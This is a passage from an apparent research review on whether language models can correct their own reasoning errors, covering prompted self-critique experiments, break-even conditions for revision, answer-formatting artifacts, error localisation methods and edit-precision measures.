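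| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

The oracle column reproduces the earlier successes, but the gains disappear without the oracle. Some of those gains may not have required much reasoning, because a model that learns its answer to a five-option question was wrong can try another option. If GPT-3.5 had guessed at random among the options it had not yet tried, two rounds would have raised its accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it achieved with the oracle.

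Huang and colleagues also tried different wordings of the prompt. GPT-4-Turbo did best on GSM8K when asked to verify its answer and explain why, and its accuracy then fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one question in 200. Llama-2 lost much more under every wording. Even with the best one, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 41.5% after two rounds. In these experiments the models clearly didn't benefit, but how much accuracy they lost depended heavily on the model and the prompt.

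The accuracies also leave c and γ mostly unknown. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, or from 191 right answers to 183. Nine answers were wrong at first, so, as Reitich works out, the first round corrected between zero and nine answers and corrupted between eight and 17. The correction rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%. The strength of the evidence also depends on the missing counts. Eight corruptions and no corrections would be hard to attribute to chance. But if corruptions and corrections were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 17 to nine would occur about one time in six.

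Because the oracle procedure never revised a right answer, the rise from 191 to 195 must consist of exactly four corrections. For GPT-3.5, Huang and colleagues did track individual answers over two rounds. On GSM8K, the model kept its first answer 74.7% of the time, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right.

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers before settling on one. Huang and colleagues tested debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K and compared it with self-consistency, which takes a vote among independent answers. Debate scored higher than a single answer, but self-consistency scored higher still for the same number of responses. A single answer scored 76.7%. With six responses, debate scored 83.2% and self-consistency 85.3%. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and self-consistency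 88.2%.

The other experiment used a writing task from the original Self-Refine work, in which the model had to include 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly say that the text must include all of them, but the feedback prompt asked the model to find any that were missing. In Huang and colleagues' replication, revision raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, the first draft reached 81.8%, and revision lowered it to 75.1%. The earlier gain had come from the feedback prompt making the requirement clear.

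### The argument from easy checking

Self-critique has a simple argument in its favour. Checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, so a model should be able to check its own work, and once it knows that something is wrong it can fix it. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give a formula that shows where each claim matters. For a system that revises only the answers it flags, the two rates become products:

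c = (share of wrong answers flagged) × (share of those repaired)

γ = (share of right answers flagged) × (share of those spoiled)

If checking were easy, the first factor in c would be large and the first factor in γ would be small. If knowing about an error were enough to fix it, the second factor in c would be close to one.

Some problems are easier to check than to solve. In graph colouring, the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring can be very hard, but checking one only requires looking at each link. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 such problems. The model solved 16 at the first attempt, but only one when it criticised and revised its own answers for up to 15 rounds. It couldn't check answers reliably, even though checking is easy in principle. It accepted only four answers in the whole experiment,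 and all four were wrong. When a reliable program did the checking instead, the score rose to nearly 40.

Many reasoning problems don't have this structure. You can't tell that 188 is the right number of desks just by looking at it, so checking it means redoing the calculation. *S$^2$R* (2025), a study of training models to verify and correct themselves, found that models tended to check by solving the problem again even when prompted not to. Such a check is a second attempt at the problem, and there is no reason to expect it to be more reliable than the first.

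The same study compared the two ways of checking on mathematical problems. With a system based on Llama 3.1 8B, solving again correctly passed 87.3% of right first answers and rejected 67.0% of wrong ones. Looking for confirmation without solving again passed 77.3% of right answers and rejected 78.2% of wrong ones. Both methods are well above guessing, but Chen and colleagues' formula shows that revision may still lower accuracy. Suppose a model starts at 90% accuracy and these figures still hold. Out of 1,000 answers, solving again would flag 67 wrong ones and 114 right ones. Even if the model repaired all 67, accuracy would fall if it spoiled more than 59% of the right answers it had flagged. If it repaired only 44% of the 67, accuracy would fall if it spoiled more than 26%.

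More recent models can partly judge their own work. *The Self-Verification Cliff* had models write eight solutions to each of 86 problems from the AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct solution for 54.7% of the problems and picked a correct one for 41.9%. This was 36% of the possible gain from sampling, while Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43%. Choosing among eight answers is somewhat different from judging one, because a model can also use disagreement between them as a clue. When *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) let models decide which of their answers to correct, they did not reliably recognise correct answers, and over repeated rounds they broke more answers than they fixed.

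The strongest evidence that a model can know about an error and still fail to fix it comes from experiments with oracle feedback, which test this most directly. Under Huang and colleagues' procedure, GPT-4 corrected four of the nine GSM8K answers it was told were wrong. On HotpotQA it corrected ten of 51, perhaps because review can't supply a fact that the model doesn't have. In the graph-colouring experiment, about 60 problems stayed unsolved despite reliable feedback, and results did not differ significantly whether the checker reported one error, all the errors or only that the answer was wrong.

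Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that hints about an error's location made all the models tested do worse. In earlier work, however, models could fix a mistake once they knew where it was, so the effect of such hints remains unsettled.

Li also found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their mistakes. After three rounds, GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% and a Claude model 61%, while a stronger DeepSeek model stayed at about 20% after the first round. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li hypothesizes from these few models that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The rest included errors in setup or logic, which a model is less likely to catch when it reviews its answer. If the hypothesis is right, c falls as models improve, while the break-even condition requires it to rise.

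### Why not answer correctly the first time?

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the right one at the start. They argue that a well-trained model with a good prompt already gives the best answer it can under those conditions. Asking for criticism adds no information about the problem, and the extra text in the prompt may pull the model away from that answer.

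Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) reply in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that models sometimes answer wrongly despite having the knowledge they need. They argue that review works like a chain of thought. The final answer depends on the question, the first reasoning and answer, and whatever the model writes while reviewing them, and this extra text can make a right answer more likely.

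The reply shows that self-correction is possible. If a model's immediate answer were always its best, asking for a chain of thought would never help, but it often does. However, the reply gives no reason to prefer revision over a longer first attempt or several independent attempts, which would also give the model more text to work with. Huang and colleagues' question applies most strongly to models that already check themselves while composing the first answer, since they may repeat the same work when asked to check again.

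### The case for self-correction

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the earlier failure to two avoidable choices, leading prompts and random sampling. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. When prompted to find problems, it responds that snakes also live in forests and switches to "tropical forest". It keeps "field" when given a neutral prompt to verify whether the answer is the most appropriate.

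Random sampling enters through the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next word. Suppose the model must decide whether its answer is right, and would say yes with probability α at temperature 1. At temperature T, the probability of a yes is

α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T))

If α is 80%, the model will reject one in five right answers of this kind at temperature 1. The probability of a yes rises to 94% at temperature 0.5 and approaches 100% as the temperature falls to zero. Lowering the temperature helps only if the correct verdict was already the more likely one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, higher temperatures hurt revision by GPT-3.5 and had less effect on GPT-4.

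One study tested GPT-3.5 on the same 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions with neutral prompts and zero temperature, varying whether the first answer included reasoning and whether the review began with a verdict or with reasons.

| First answer | Order of the review | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | Verdict, then reasons | 75.92 | 76.00 | +1 |
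| With reasoning | Reasons, then verdict | 75.92 | 76.49 | +7 |
| Without reasoning | Verdict, then reasons | 75.35 | 74.77 | −7 |
| Without reasoning | Reasons, then verdict | 75.35 | 75.92 | +7 |

Even the worst row is much better than the fall from 75.8% to 38.1% that Huang and colleagues found on this test, and the choice of prompt probably explains much of the difference. But a gain of one or seven questions is very weak evidence that the model can correct itself. In the last row, revision only brought the model to 75.92%, the same accuracy it reached without revision when the first prompt asked for reasoning. Neutral wording does not always prevent a loss, either. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 both lost accuracy when Huang and colleagues told them, at zero temperature, that the answer might be correct or incorrect.

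*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* uses a stricter version of the neutral approach. Its critic prompt tells the model not to assume that the answer is right or wrong, to flag an error only if it can identify a specific mistake, to write "No errors found" otherwise, and not to give a new answer. Unlike a prompt to find problems, this prompt makes leaving the answer unchanged a normal outcome of the review.

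*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison, with more favourable results. It introduces a benchmark called CorrectBench and tests 11 methods on seven sets of about 100 questions each. The table gives average accuracy over several models for some of the methods that use no outside tools. Huang and colleagues' prompts mostly followed RCI. Chain-of-Verification has the model check its first answer before giving a final one, and Reflexion has it reflect on a failed attempt before trying again. GPQA consists of difficult science questions and MATH of competition problems.

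| Method | CommonSenseQA | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary first answer | 79.96 | 18.56 | 86.46 | 75.12 |
| Chain of thought, no revision | 78.03 | 16.52 | 91.96 | 72.59 |
| RCI | 76.29 | 19.98 | 87.00 | 74.92 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 78.54 | 37.41 | 92.23 | 79.30 |
| Self-Refine | 81.06 | 40.69 | 91.74 | 81.77 |
| Reflexion without its tools | 63.89 | 19.25 | 67.64 | 65.01 |

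Tie and colleagues conclude that self-correction can improve accuracy, especially on complex tasks. The results for Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification support that conclusion, but those for the other methods don't. RCI made little difference on most of these tests, which is closer to the 2023 results than the overall conclusion suggests, and Reflexion did much worse without the tools it was designed for. On GSM8K, a single chain of thought matched the best revision methods with less computation. Models trained for long reasoning gained less, and DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues put in that group, stayed close to its starting accuracy on most tests. Tie and colleagues suggest that its built-in checking left little for another round to improve.

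The disagreement is smaller if the answer depends on the kind of task. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found no successful demonstration of self-correction on general tasks when the only feedback came from prompting the model itself. Correction did work when models had reliable external feedback or large-scale training in self-correction. The survey also allows that prompted self-feedback may work on tasks that are unusually well suited to it, such as those with answers that break into separately checkable parts.

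A list of cities in Portugal is an answer of that kind. "Is Porto in Portugal?" is a simpler question than the original, and a mistake about one city doesn't affect the others. The number of desks, by contrast, is a single figure at the end of a chain of steps. According to Chen and colleagues, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* found a similar pattern, in which self-correction helped on some tasks where the model could check explicit constraints but failed on open reasoning. The argument from easy checking therefore holds for tasks where a model can carry out the easier check.

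### Repeated revision

A single round of revision might do harm that later rounds undo. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), study this by treating each answer as being in one of two states, correct or incorrect. In every round, a wrong answer becomes right with probability c and a right one becomes wrong with probability γ. If the two rates stay constant, and an answer's chance of changing depends only on its current state, the result is a two-state Markov process. Accuracy after round k + 1 is

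pₖ₊₁ = (1 − γ)pₖ + c(1 − pₖ)

Accuracy stops changing when gains equal losses, which happens at c/(c + γ). Each round multiplies the distance from that level by 1 − c − γ. With c at 30% and γ at 5%, accuracy approaches 85.7% wherever it starts. A model that starts at 75% rises to 78.75% and then 81.2%, while one that starts at 95% falls to 91.75% and then 89.6%. If a procedure fails the break-even test in the first round, further rounds keep lowering accuracy towards the level set by c and γ.

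The group that had separated confidence from critique derived an equivalent formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). They reported that one round was enough to estimate the curve and that their predictions closely matched the measured accuracy of several models.

If the rates were constant, GPT-4's three scores on GSM8K (95.5%, 91.5% and 89.0%) would be enough to settle the question the single-round figures left open. They would imply a correction rate of about 32%, a corruption rate of about 5.7% and an eventual accuracy near 85%. But the scores come from 200 questions, and there are good reasons to doubt that the rates are constant.

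In Liu and Meng's procedure, as defined by the equations in an earlier version called *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* (2026), the model sees only the question, its previous answer and a prompt to refine it. The text of each new answer therefore depends only on the current text, but whether the new answer is correct need not depend only on whether the current one is. Some wrong answers are slips that most attempts would fix, and others are wrong because the problem is beyond the model. The model fixes the slips early, so the remaining errors are harder to correct and c falls. Li's DeepSeek results fit this pattern, since nearly all the corrections came in the first round. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which had GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly repair their own programs, likewise found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task.

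Liu and Meng tested seven models on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. Revision raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, made no difference for o4-mini, and lowered it for the other four models, including GPT-5. The three models that didn't lose accuracy all had corruption rates below 0.5%. Liu and Meng describe this as a sharp boundary, but by their own formula no single boundary can apply to every model, because the correction rate needed to break even depends on initial accuracy. With a corruption rate of 0.5%, a model that starts at 95% accuracy must correct 9.5% of its wrong answers to break even, while one that starts at 75% must correct only 1.5%.

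Liu and Meng then changed the prompt so that the model had to verify its answer before revising it. For GPT-4o-mini, this lowered γ from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. This is good evidence that corruption caused the loss, and also that removing corruption is not enough for a real improvement. Once a model stops corrupting right answers, any gain has to come from raising c, which they think would probably take further training.

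### Answers that only become readable

All these figures depend on a program that reads the final answer from the model's text. If the program can't find one, it marks the question wrong. Suppose a model works out that the company needs 188 desks but runs out of space before writing its final line. When someone asks it to review its work, it writes "188" in the right place. This is scored as a correction, although the model's answer hasn't changed.

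Chen and colleagues measure how much this matters by sorting answers according to whether the program could read them before and after revision. The change in accuracy then splits exactly into three parts:

total change = changed answers + recovered formatting − lost formatting

The first term covers only questions where the answers before and after revision are both readable. The second counts unreadable answers that revision replaced with right ones, and the third counts right answers that it replaced with unreadable ones. In the example above, the whole gain would count as recovered formatting.

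The experiments covered 29 combinations of model and test, using Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and Gemma-4-12B. In 12 of these combinations, the program couldn't read a substantial share of the answers, and formatting accounted for more of the change than revised answers did. Formatting could also reverse the result. Revision seemed harmful when the prompts often led the model to run out of space during the review. It seemed helpful once the prompts were repaired, because most of the remaining failures were then in the first answer. Changed answers contributed little in both cases.

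Sorting answers this way can't prove that formatting caused the changes, because a model might fix its reasoning and its formatting together. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the models' original reasoning unchanged and forced the models to state an answer in a valid format. If formatting was the problem, most of the apparent effect of revision should disappear. Across 14 combinations, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the part due to changed answers. It closed the gap completely in two combinations, but only partly in the two with the largest effects.

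The test has limits, several of which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Forcing an answer is a small new request, so the model may not give the answer it had in effect already reached. Revision also helps determine which questions have two readable answers, so that group is a selected sample. The researchers added their rule for excluding unreadable data after seeing the first results. Most of the models were small, and the comparison between sizes used only four versions of Qwen. Two much larger models showed the same pattern more strongly, with no net contribution from changed answers in any of five combinations and total gains of up to 27.5 points. However, that part of the study had less statistical power.

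Chen and colleagues go further and say that changed answers are a minority of what the field has measured as self-correction. Their data can't establish that for other people's experiments, many of which used different models and ways of reading answers, but they do give a reason to recheck surprising gains. CorrectBench's largest improvement was on GPQA, where first answers averaged 18.56%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score below that suggests that something other than a lack of knowledge lowered it, and missing or unreadable answers are a plausible cause. Tie and colleagues sent ambiguous and incomplete responses to human and model judges, but judges can't credit an answer that the model never wrote.

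The smallest Qwen models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, often made their answers worse when they revised, while models with 4 to 12 billion parameters mostly kept their answers. This leaves little room for improvement from revising only when the model's confidence is low. Chen and colleagues calculated how well confidence would have to separate right answers from wrong ones for selective revision to gain even one percentage point. The smallest models had many errors to correct, but their confidence was too unreliable to identify them. The larger models had better confidence signals but almost nothing to gain from revising. Only one combination of model and test looked even marginally worthwhile, and its gain on held-out questions was negligible.

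## Finding and repairing the faulty step

A model reviewing its desk calculation may correctly flag the answer of 189 as suspect without identifying the 34 as the first error. Detecting a wrong answer, locating the first faulty step and fixing that step are separate tasks, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. Accuracy before and after revision doesn't show which task the model failed.

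### Locating a mistake and correcting it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 chains of thought from Google's PaLM 2 on five kinds of problem, including sorting words alphabetically and multi-step arithmetic. For four of the five, people without special expertise marked the first mistake in each chain, with almost perfect agreement. For the fifth, a program did most of the marking.

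Language models did much worse at the same task. They had to give the number of the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, answering correctly for 52.87% of the chains when it judged one step at a time. Judging each step separately, and giving reasons for each verdict, also made models more likely to report mistakes in chains that had none. Tyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because each extra verdict is another chance of a false alarm. If a model wrongly rejected 5% of sound steps at random, it would find fault with 46% of sound 12-step chains.

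To test whether mistakes could be fixed, the researchers gave the procedure the true location of the mistake. It cut the chain just before the faulty step, had PaLM 2 write up to eight new versions of the step until one differed from the original, and let the model continue to a new answer. For comparison, they also cut chains at random places.

| Problem | True location: wrong answers corrected | True location: right answers corrupted | Random location: wrong answers corrected | Random location: right answers corrupted |
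|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 0% | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 15.9% |

Cutting the reasoning at a random place corrected some answers, so part of the benefit came from trying again. Knowing the error's true location raised the correction rate by a factor of 1.7 to 3.5. Still, "can correct them" somewhat overstates the result, because PaLM 2 left more than half of the wrong answers wrong on every kind of problem.

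The procedure corrupted some right answers even though it changed only chains that contained a mistake, because some of those chains had reached the right answer anyway. Its net effect depends on how many first answers were right. For the shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues calculate that it would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. The break-even point is an initial accuracy of about 87%.

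They also simulated less reliable ways of locating the mistake. On most tasks, the correction rate exceeded the corruption rate once the location was right 60–70% of the time, though a system whose first answers are mostly right would need higher accuracy. A small model they trained to locate mistakes beat a prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy ranged from only 6% to 38%.

Li's later finding that hints about an error's location made models do worse may not contradict these results. Tyen and colleagues deleted the faulty step and everything after it, so PaLM 2 continued from sound text without being told where its mistake was. A hint adds words to the prompt and can leave the faulty reasoning there.

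*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still struggled to find the first error in a student's solution, even when they could see a correct one. Comparing the two solutions is not enough to find the error, because a student's solution can differ from the correct one without being wrong. Both studies predate the strongest models of late 2026.

### Going back to the last sound step

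One possible reason for the difficulty is that an ordinary chain of thought has no clear boundaries between steps. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* tests a method called Thought-ICS that creates those boundaries while the model is writing:

1. Generate. A program asks the model for a single observation, calculation or deduction, adds it to the chain, and repeats the request until the model states an answer.
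2. Verify. The model judges whether the answer is right, or an oracle does. If the verdict is yes, the program returns the answer.
3. Localise. The model reads the numbered chain and names the first wrong step. If it can't find one, the process ends.
4. Go back. The program deletes that step and everything after it.
5. Resample. The model continues from the remaining steps to a new answer, which goes back to step 2. The process ends after a set number of rounds.

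Unlike PaLM 2 in the earlier experiment, the model has to find the mistake itself. The researchers tested this on eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, using six sets of problems in mathematics, science and everyday knowledge. For comparison, they also had the models write an ordinary chain of thought and then quote the passage they identified as containing the error.

When models reasoned in separate steps, 60–80% of the cuts left an error-free prefix (no mistakes before the cut), compared with 30–45% for ordinary chains of thought. Models were two to four times as likely to reach the right answer from an error-free prefix as from one that still contained the error. With an oracle as the verifier, Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 20–40% over an ordinary chain of thought, although some of that gain came from writing in separate steps, before any correction.

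The prefix figures depend on how the first error is located. The researchers used labels from three other models, which all marked the same step only 51% of the time. When the labels differed, the researchers took the earliest marked step. The location was even less certain for ordinary chains of thought, where the three labels matched only 58% of the time, even allowing a difference of a tenth of the solution's length. The figures are therefore better for comparing the two formats than for measuring absolute accuracy.

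Always blaming the first step would guarantee an error-free prefix, but the larger models didn't do this. Their choices clustered around the reference step, while smaller models more often chose a step that was too late. The advantage of an error-free prefix may partly reflect differences in problem difficulty, because a model is probably better at locating errors in problems it finds easier to solve.

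Without an oracle, verification was the weak point. The researchers tried a single verdict from the model and three ways of combining nine verdicts. The last column of the table below applies the break-even condition to their results.

| Revise if | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Wrong answers fixed (c) | Right answers broken (γ) | Revision helps only if initial accuracy is below |
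|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single verdict is "wrong" | 68.3% | 66.9% | 6.2% | 10.9% | 36% |
| Any of nine is "wrong" | 94.6% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 21.4% | 27% |
| Most of nine are "wrong" | 70.2% | 69.9% | 6.3% | 12.7% | 33% |
| All nine are "wrong" | 34.7% | 94.6% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 37% |

Requiring more agreement before each revision protected right answers but left more wrong ones uncorrected, and the break-even point barely moved. The verdicts also got worse over repeated rounds, as models increasingly failed to recognise right answers.

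A better guide was how the process ended.

| How the process ended | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model accepted an answer | 6.4% | 2.5% | +3.9 |
| The model judged the answer wrong but found no wrong step | 2.0% | 51.3% | −49.3 |
| The rounds ran out | 5.4% | 77.4% | −72.0 |

The last column is the difference between two rates, not a change in accuracy. If the percentages have the same denominators as in the previous table, even the first kind of ending would lower accuracy in a group where more than 72% of the first answers were right. The other two endings are clearly bad. When a model calls an answer wrong but can't find an error in it, the answer may well be right.

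The researchers therefore added a rule that the program discards all revisions and returns the first answer after either of the two bad endings. With this rule, Thought-ICS gained more than Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification on seven of the eight models. The researchers chose the rule after seeing the break rates and evaluated it on the same six benchmarks, so it may help less on others.

### Which later steps to keep

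Thought-ICS is only partly local repair, because it keeps the steps before the error but discards and recomputes everything after it, including steps that didn't depend on the error. In the desk example, the model works out the rent last, so going back to the 34 deletes the rent along with the staff totals, and the model has to calculate it again.

Recalculating one line takes little compute, but a long report may contain many such lines. Suppose 40 later lines are unrelated to the error, and the model has an independent 2% chance of getting each one wrong when it regenerates them. Regenerating all 40 would introduce at least one new mistake about 55% of the time.

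Repairing only the dependents avoids this risk, but it requires a dependency record like those truth maintenance systems keep, and any link missing from the record leaves a wrong line in place. Discarding everything after the fault can't miss a dependent, because a step can depend only on earlier ones. In a short calculation where each step uses the last, the two methods delete the same lines. They differ most in long answers with many separate parts, where a fairly complete record would save a lot of sound work. The Thought-ICS experiments didn't test repairing only the dependents, so they don't show how much work this would save.

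### When the visible failure is not the cause

Repairing dependents works only if the repair starts at the faulty step. Finding that step is harder for agents, because one bad decision can affect several later ones. Suppose an agent wrongly calculates that 34 people will leave, orders 189 desks and then exceeds the furniture budget. The overspending shows that something is wrong, but choosing cheaper desks would leave the staff count wrong for the next task.

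*Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (Song and Cai, conference paper, May 2027) represents a failed run as a planning graph. Each node is a decision or intermediate result, and each link shows that one node depends on another. The paper's method, ReCore, looks for a connected group of nodes whose repair would do most to stop errors from spreading.

The underlying model follows two kinds of error. A node can contain a wrong result, and a link can be wrong because a decision drew on the wrong observation. Let x be the size of the node errors and a the size of the link errors. Apart from any new mistakes, the errors after one more step are at most

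x′ = L_X·x + L_A·a

a′ = M_X·x + M_A·a

L_X and M_A measure how far each kind of error carries over. L_A and M_X measure how far each kind produces the other. The long-run growth factor, called the spectral radius, is

ρ = ½[L_X + M_A + √((L_X − M_A)² + 4·L_A·M_X)]

Old errors fade if ρ is below one and can grow if it is above one. Suppose L_X and M_A are both 0.8. If the two kinds of error didn't interact, each would shrink by a fifth at each step. But if they do interact, with L_A and M_X both 0.3, ρ is 1.1 and together the errors can grow by 10% a step. So a node with a modest error can matter more than the node with the largest error.

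ReCore scores each node by its observed error, the connections around it and the local interaction between node and link errors. It grows a group from each of the six highest-scoring nodes by adding neighbouring nodes, favouring those that have large errors and reduce ρ for the rest of the graph. It stops when no neighbour reduces ρ or the group reaches 20 nodes, then removes any node that makes no difference. A language model receives only the best group, with the links in and around it.

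Song and Cai tested the selection on 50 artificial planning graphs with about 26 nodes each. They injected errors near the start, let them spread, and measured the error that remained some steps after each repair.

| What the repair covered | Nodes repaired | Error after 4 steps | Error after 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest visible error | 1.0 | 99.0 | 185.2 |
| The five largest visible errors | 5.0 | 46.6 | 107.6 |
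| Everything within two links of the largest error | 18.3 | 27.5 | 92.8 |
| Dependents, followed until the error became small | 7.3 | 4.9 | 61.1 |
| ReCore's core | 8.3 | 6.0 | 6.3 |

Following the dependents did well at first, matching the actually corrupted region slightly better than ReCore did, but the errors it missed kept growing.

GPT-4o-mini correctly identified the node where a failure began 50% of the time when shown the part of the graph that ReCore selected, which took 855 tokens on average. It was right 24% of the time when shown the whole graph, which took 2,157 tokens, and 0.7% of the time when shown only the node with the largest error, since that node was rarely the cause.

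In another comparison, on 200 failures, ReCore and whole-graph repair each succeeded 62.5% of the time, but ReCore used 2,278 tokens per success and whole-graph repair used 17,371. Repairing only the three nodes with the largest errors succeeded 62% of the time and used just 968 tokens per success. ReCore's advantage over this simpler method was that it cut downstream error by 60% rather than 47%.

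These conditions were favourable because the program had the size of the error at every node, and a "repair" meant setting the selected errors to zero. A real model would have to produce correct replacements. Song and Cai also tested ReCore on 30 recorded failures of multi-agent systems, where no error sizes were available. ReCore selected about two steps per failure, and these included the true mistake 80% of the time. A neighbourhood of about five steps included it 60% of the time. That is promising, but the sample is small and the test covers only finding the mistake, not repairing it.

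### Limits on what an edit may change

Telling a model which part is wrong doesn't stop it from rewriting the rest. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* measures edit precision, the share of a coding model's edits that were necessary. GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed more than 76% of the tests, but their precision was below 45% even when the prompt told them to make minimal fixes. Letting models debug over several rounds or work as agents did not help much.

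Counting changed lines doesn't capture all of the harm, because a short patch can add branches or nesting that make the code harder to review. Zhu and colleagues, whose planted bugs have a known smallest fix, therefore also measure added complexity. They report that training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred behaviour, made edits more faithful without making the code less correct.

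Gao, Dai and colleagues had already argued in *RARR* (2022) that a correction to prose and its side effects should be scored separately. Their system, RARR, takes a model-written passage, generates questions about its claims and searches the web for answers. If a source contradicts the passage, a language model edits the passage to match the source. RARR rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the original length.

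One score, attribution, is the share of sentences that the retrieved sources fully support. It can't be the only score, because an editor could get 100% by replacing the passage with a copy of a source. The other score is

preservation = intent × max(1 − edit distance/original length, 0)

Intent is 1 if human judges find that the revision fully keeps the purpose of the original, and 0 otherwise. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other.

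On passages answering factual questions, an earlier editor called EFEC raised attribution from 35.4% to 48.3%, while RARR raised it to 43.4%. But EFEC's preservation score was 10.4%, compared with 83.1% for RARR. EFEC often reduced a passage to one sentence, which made it easier to support but less informative. Gao and colleagues note that EFEC's training data contained only single sentences, so the editor was not designed for this task.

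When RARR did not check for disagreement before each edit, it changed more of these passages, and an automatic attribution score after editing was 50.6% instead of 54.9%.

RARR adds web pages to the evidence after the model has written its answer. It returns up to five supporting extracts with the new text, so the change of evidence is not silent and a reader can reject a poor source. In one case, RARR wrongly changed the network of a television series from NBC to MeTV, which had only shown repeats.

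A high preservation score can also hide an unfinished repair. In another example, the question is whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five on his fingers. The original answer gives him five fingers on each hand and concludes that one hand is enough. RARR found a source that gives him four and corrected the number, but it kept the conclusion. This edit would score almost perfectly on edit distance, although the conclusion no longer follows. A useful preservation score would cover only the parts that do not depend on the fault. A cap on edit size should also exempt the parts that do, since it could otherwise block necessary changes to them.

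### Accepting a change only when checks support it

A small edit in the right place can still be wrong, so a system also needs a rule for accepting it. GuardedRepair, the system described in *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning* (Xia, 2026), keeps the first answer unless rule-based checks support a replacement. It looks for warning signs such as incorrect arithmetic or a quantity attached to the wrong thing. If it finds any, a second, stronger model writes up to three new solutions. A program rejects a new solution if its format is faulty, if it shows serious warning signs, or if its written calculations don't support the final answer. The program has no access to the correct answer, and no language model acts as judge.

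On the 1,319 GSM8K problems, the first model gave 1,261 right answers and 58 wrong ones. The warning signs were a poor detector, flagging 43 of the wrong answers but also 465 of the right ones. The acceptance rule compensated by allowing only 20 replacements, of which 17 corrected a wrong answer and three replaced one wrong answer with another. Accuracy rose from 95.60% to 96.89%.

Xia compared this with using the stronger model more freely.

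| Method | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve every problem again | 13 | 47 | 93.03% |
| Solve only the flagged problems again | 13 | 7 | 96.06% |
| Solve flagged problems three times, with the same checks | 12 | 3 | 96.29% |
| GuardedRepair | 17 | 0 | 96.89% |

The method in the third row makes as many calls to the stronger model as GuardedRepair, but doesn't show it the first solution or the warning. Most of the improvement over the first row came from leaving unflagged answers alone. Surprisingly, the stronger model in the first row scored lower than the weaker one it was meant to correct. Problems with output format or length, which Chen and colleagues found in other experiments, might account for some of the 47 broken answers.

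GuardedRepair broke no correct answers in its main run on 1,319 problems, but that result is compatible with a true breakage rate of up to about 0.23%. Some repeat runs on the same first answers did break a few correct ones, as did a version that wrote two new solutions instead of three. The checks also rejected correct repairs for eight problems. In one, the new solution correctly calculated a daily deficit of 525 calories, but the system kept the wrong answer, 31, because a warning about quantities remained.

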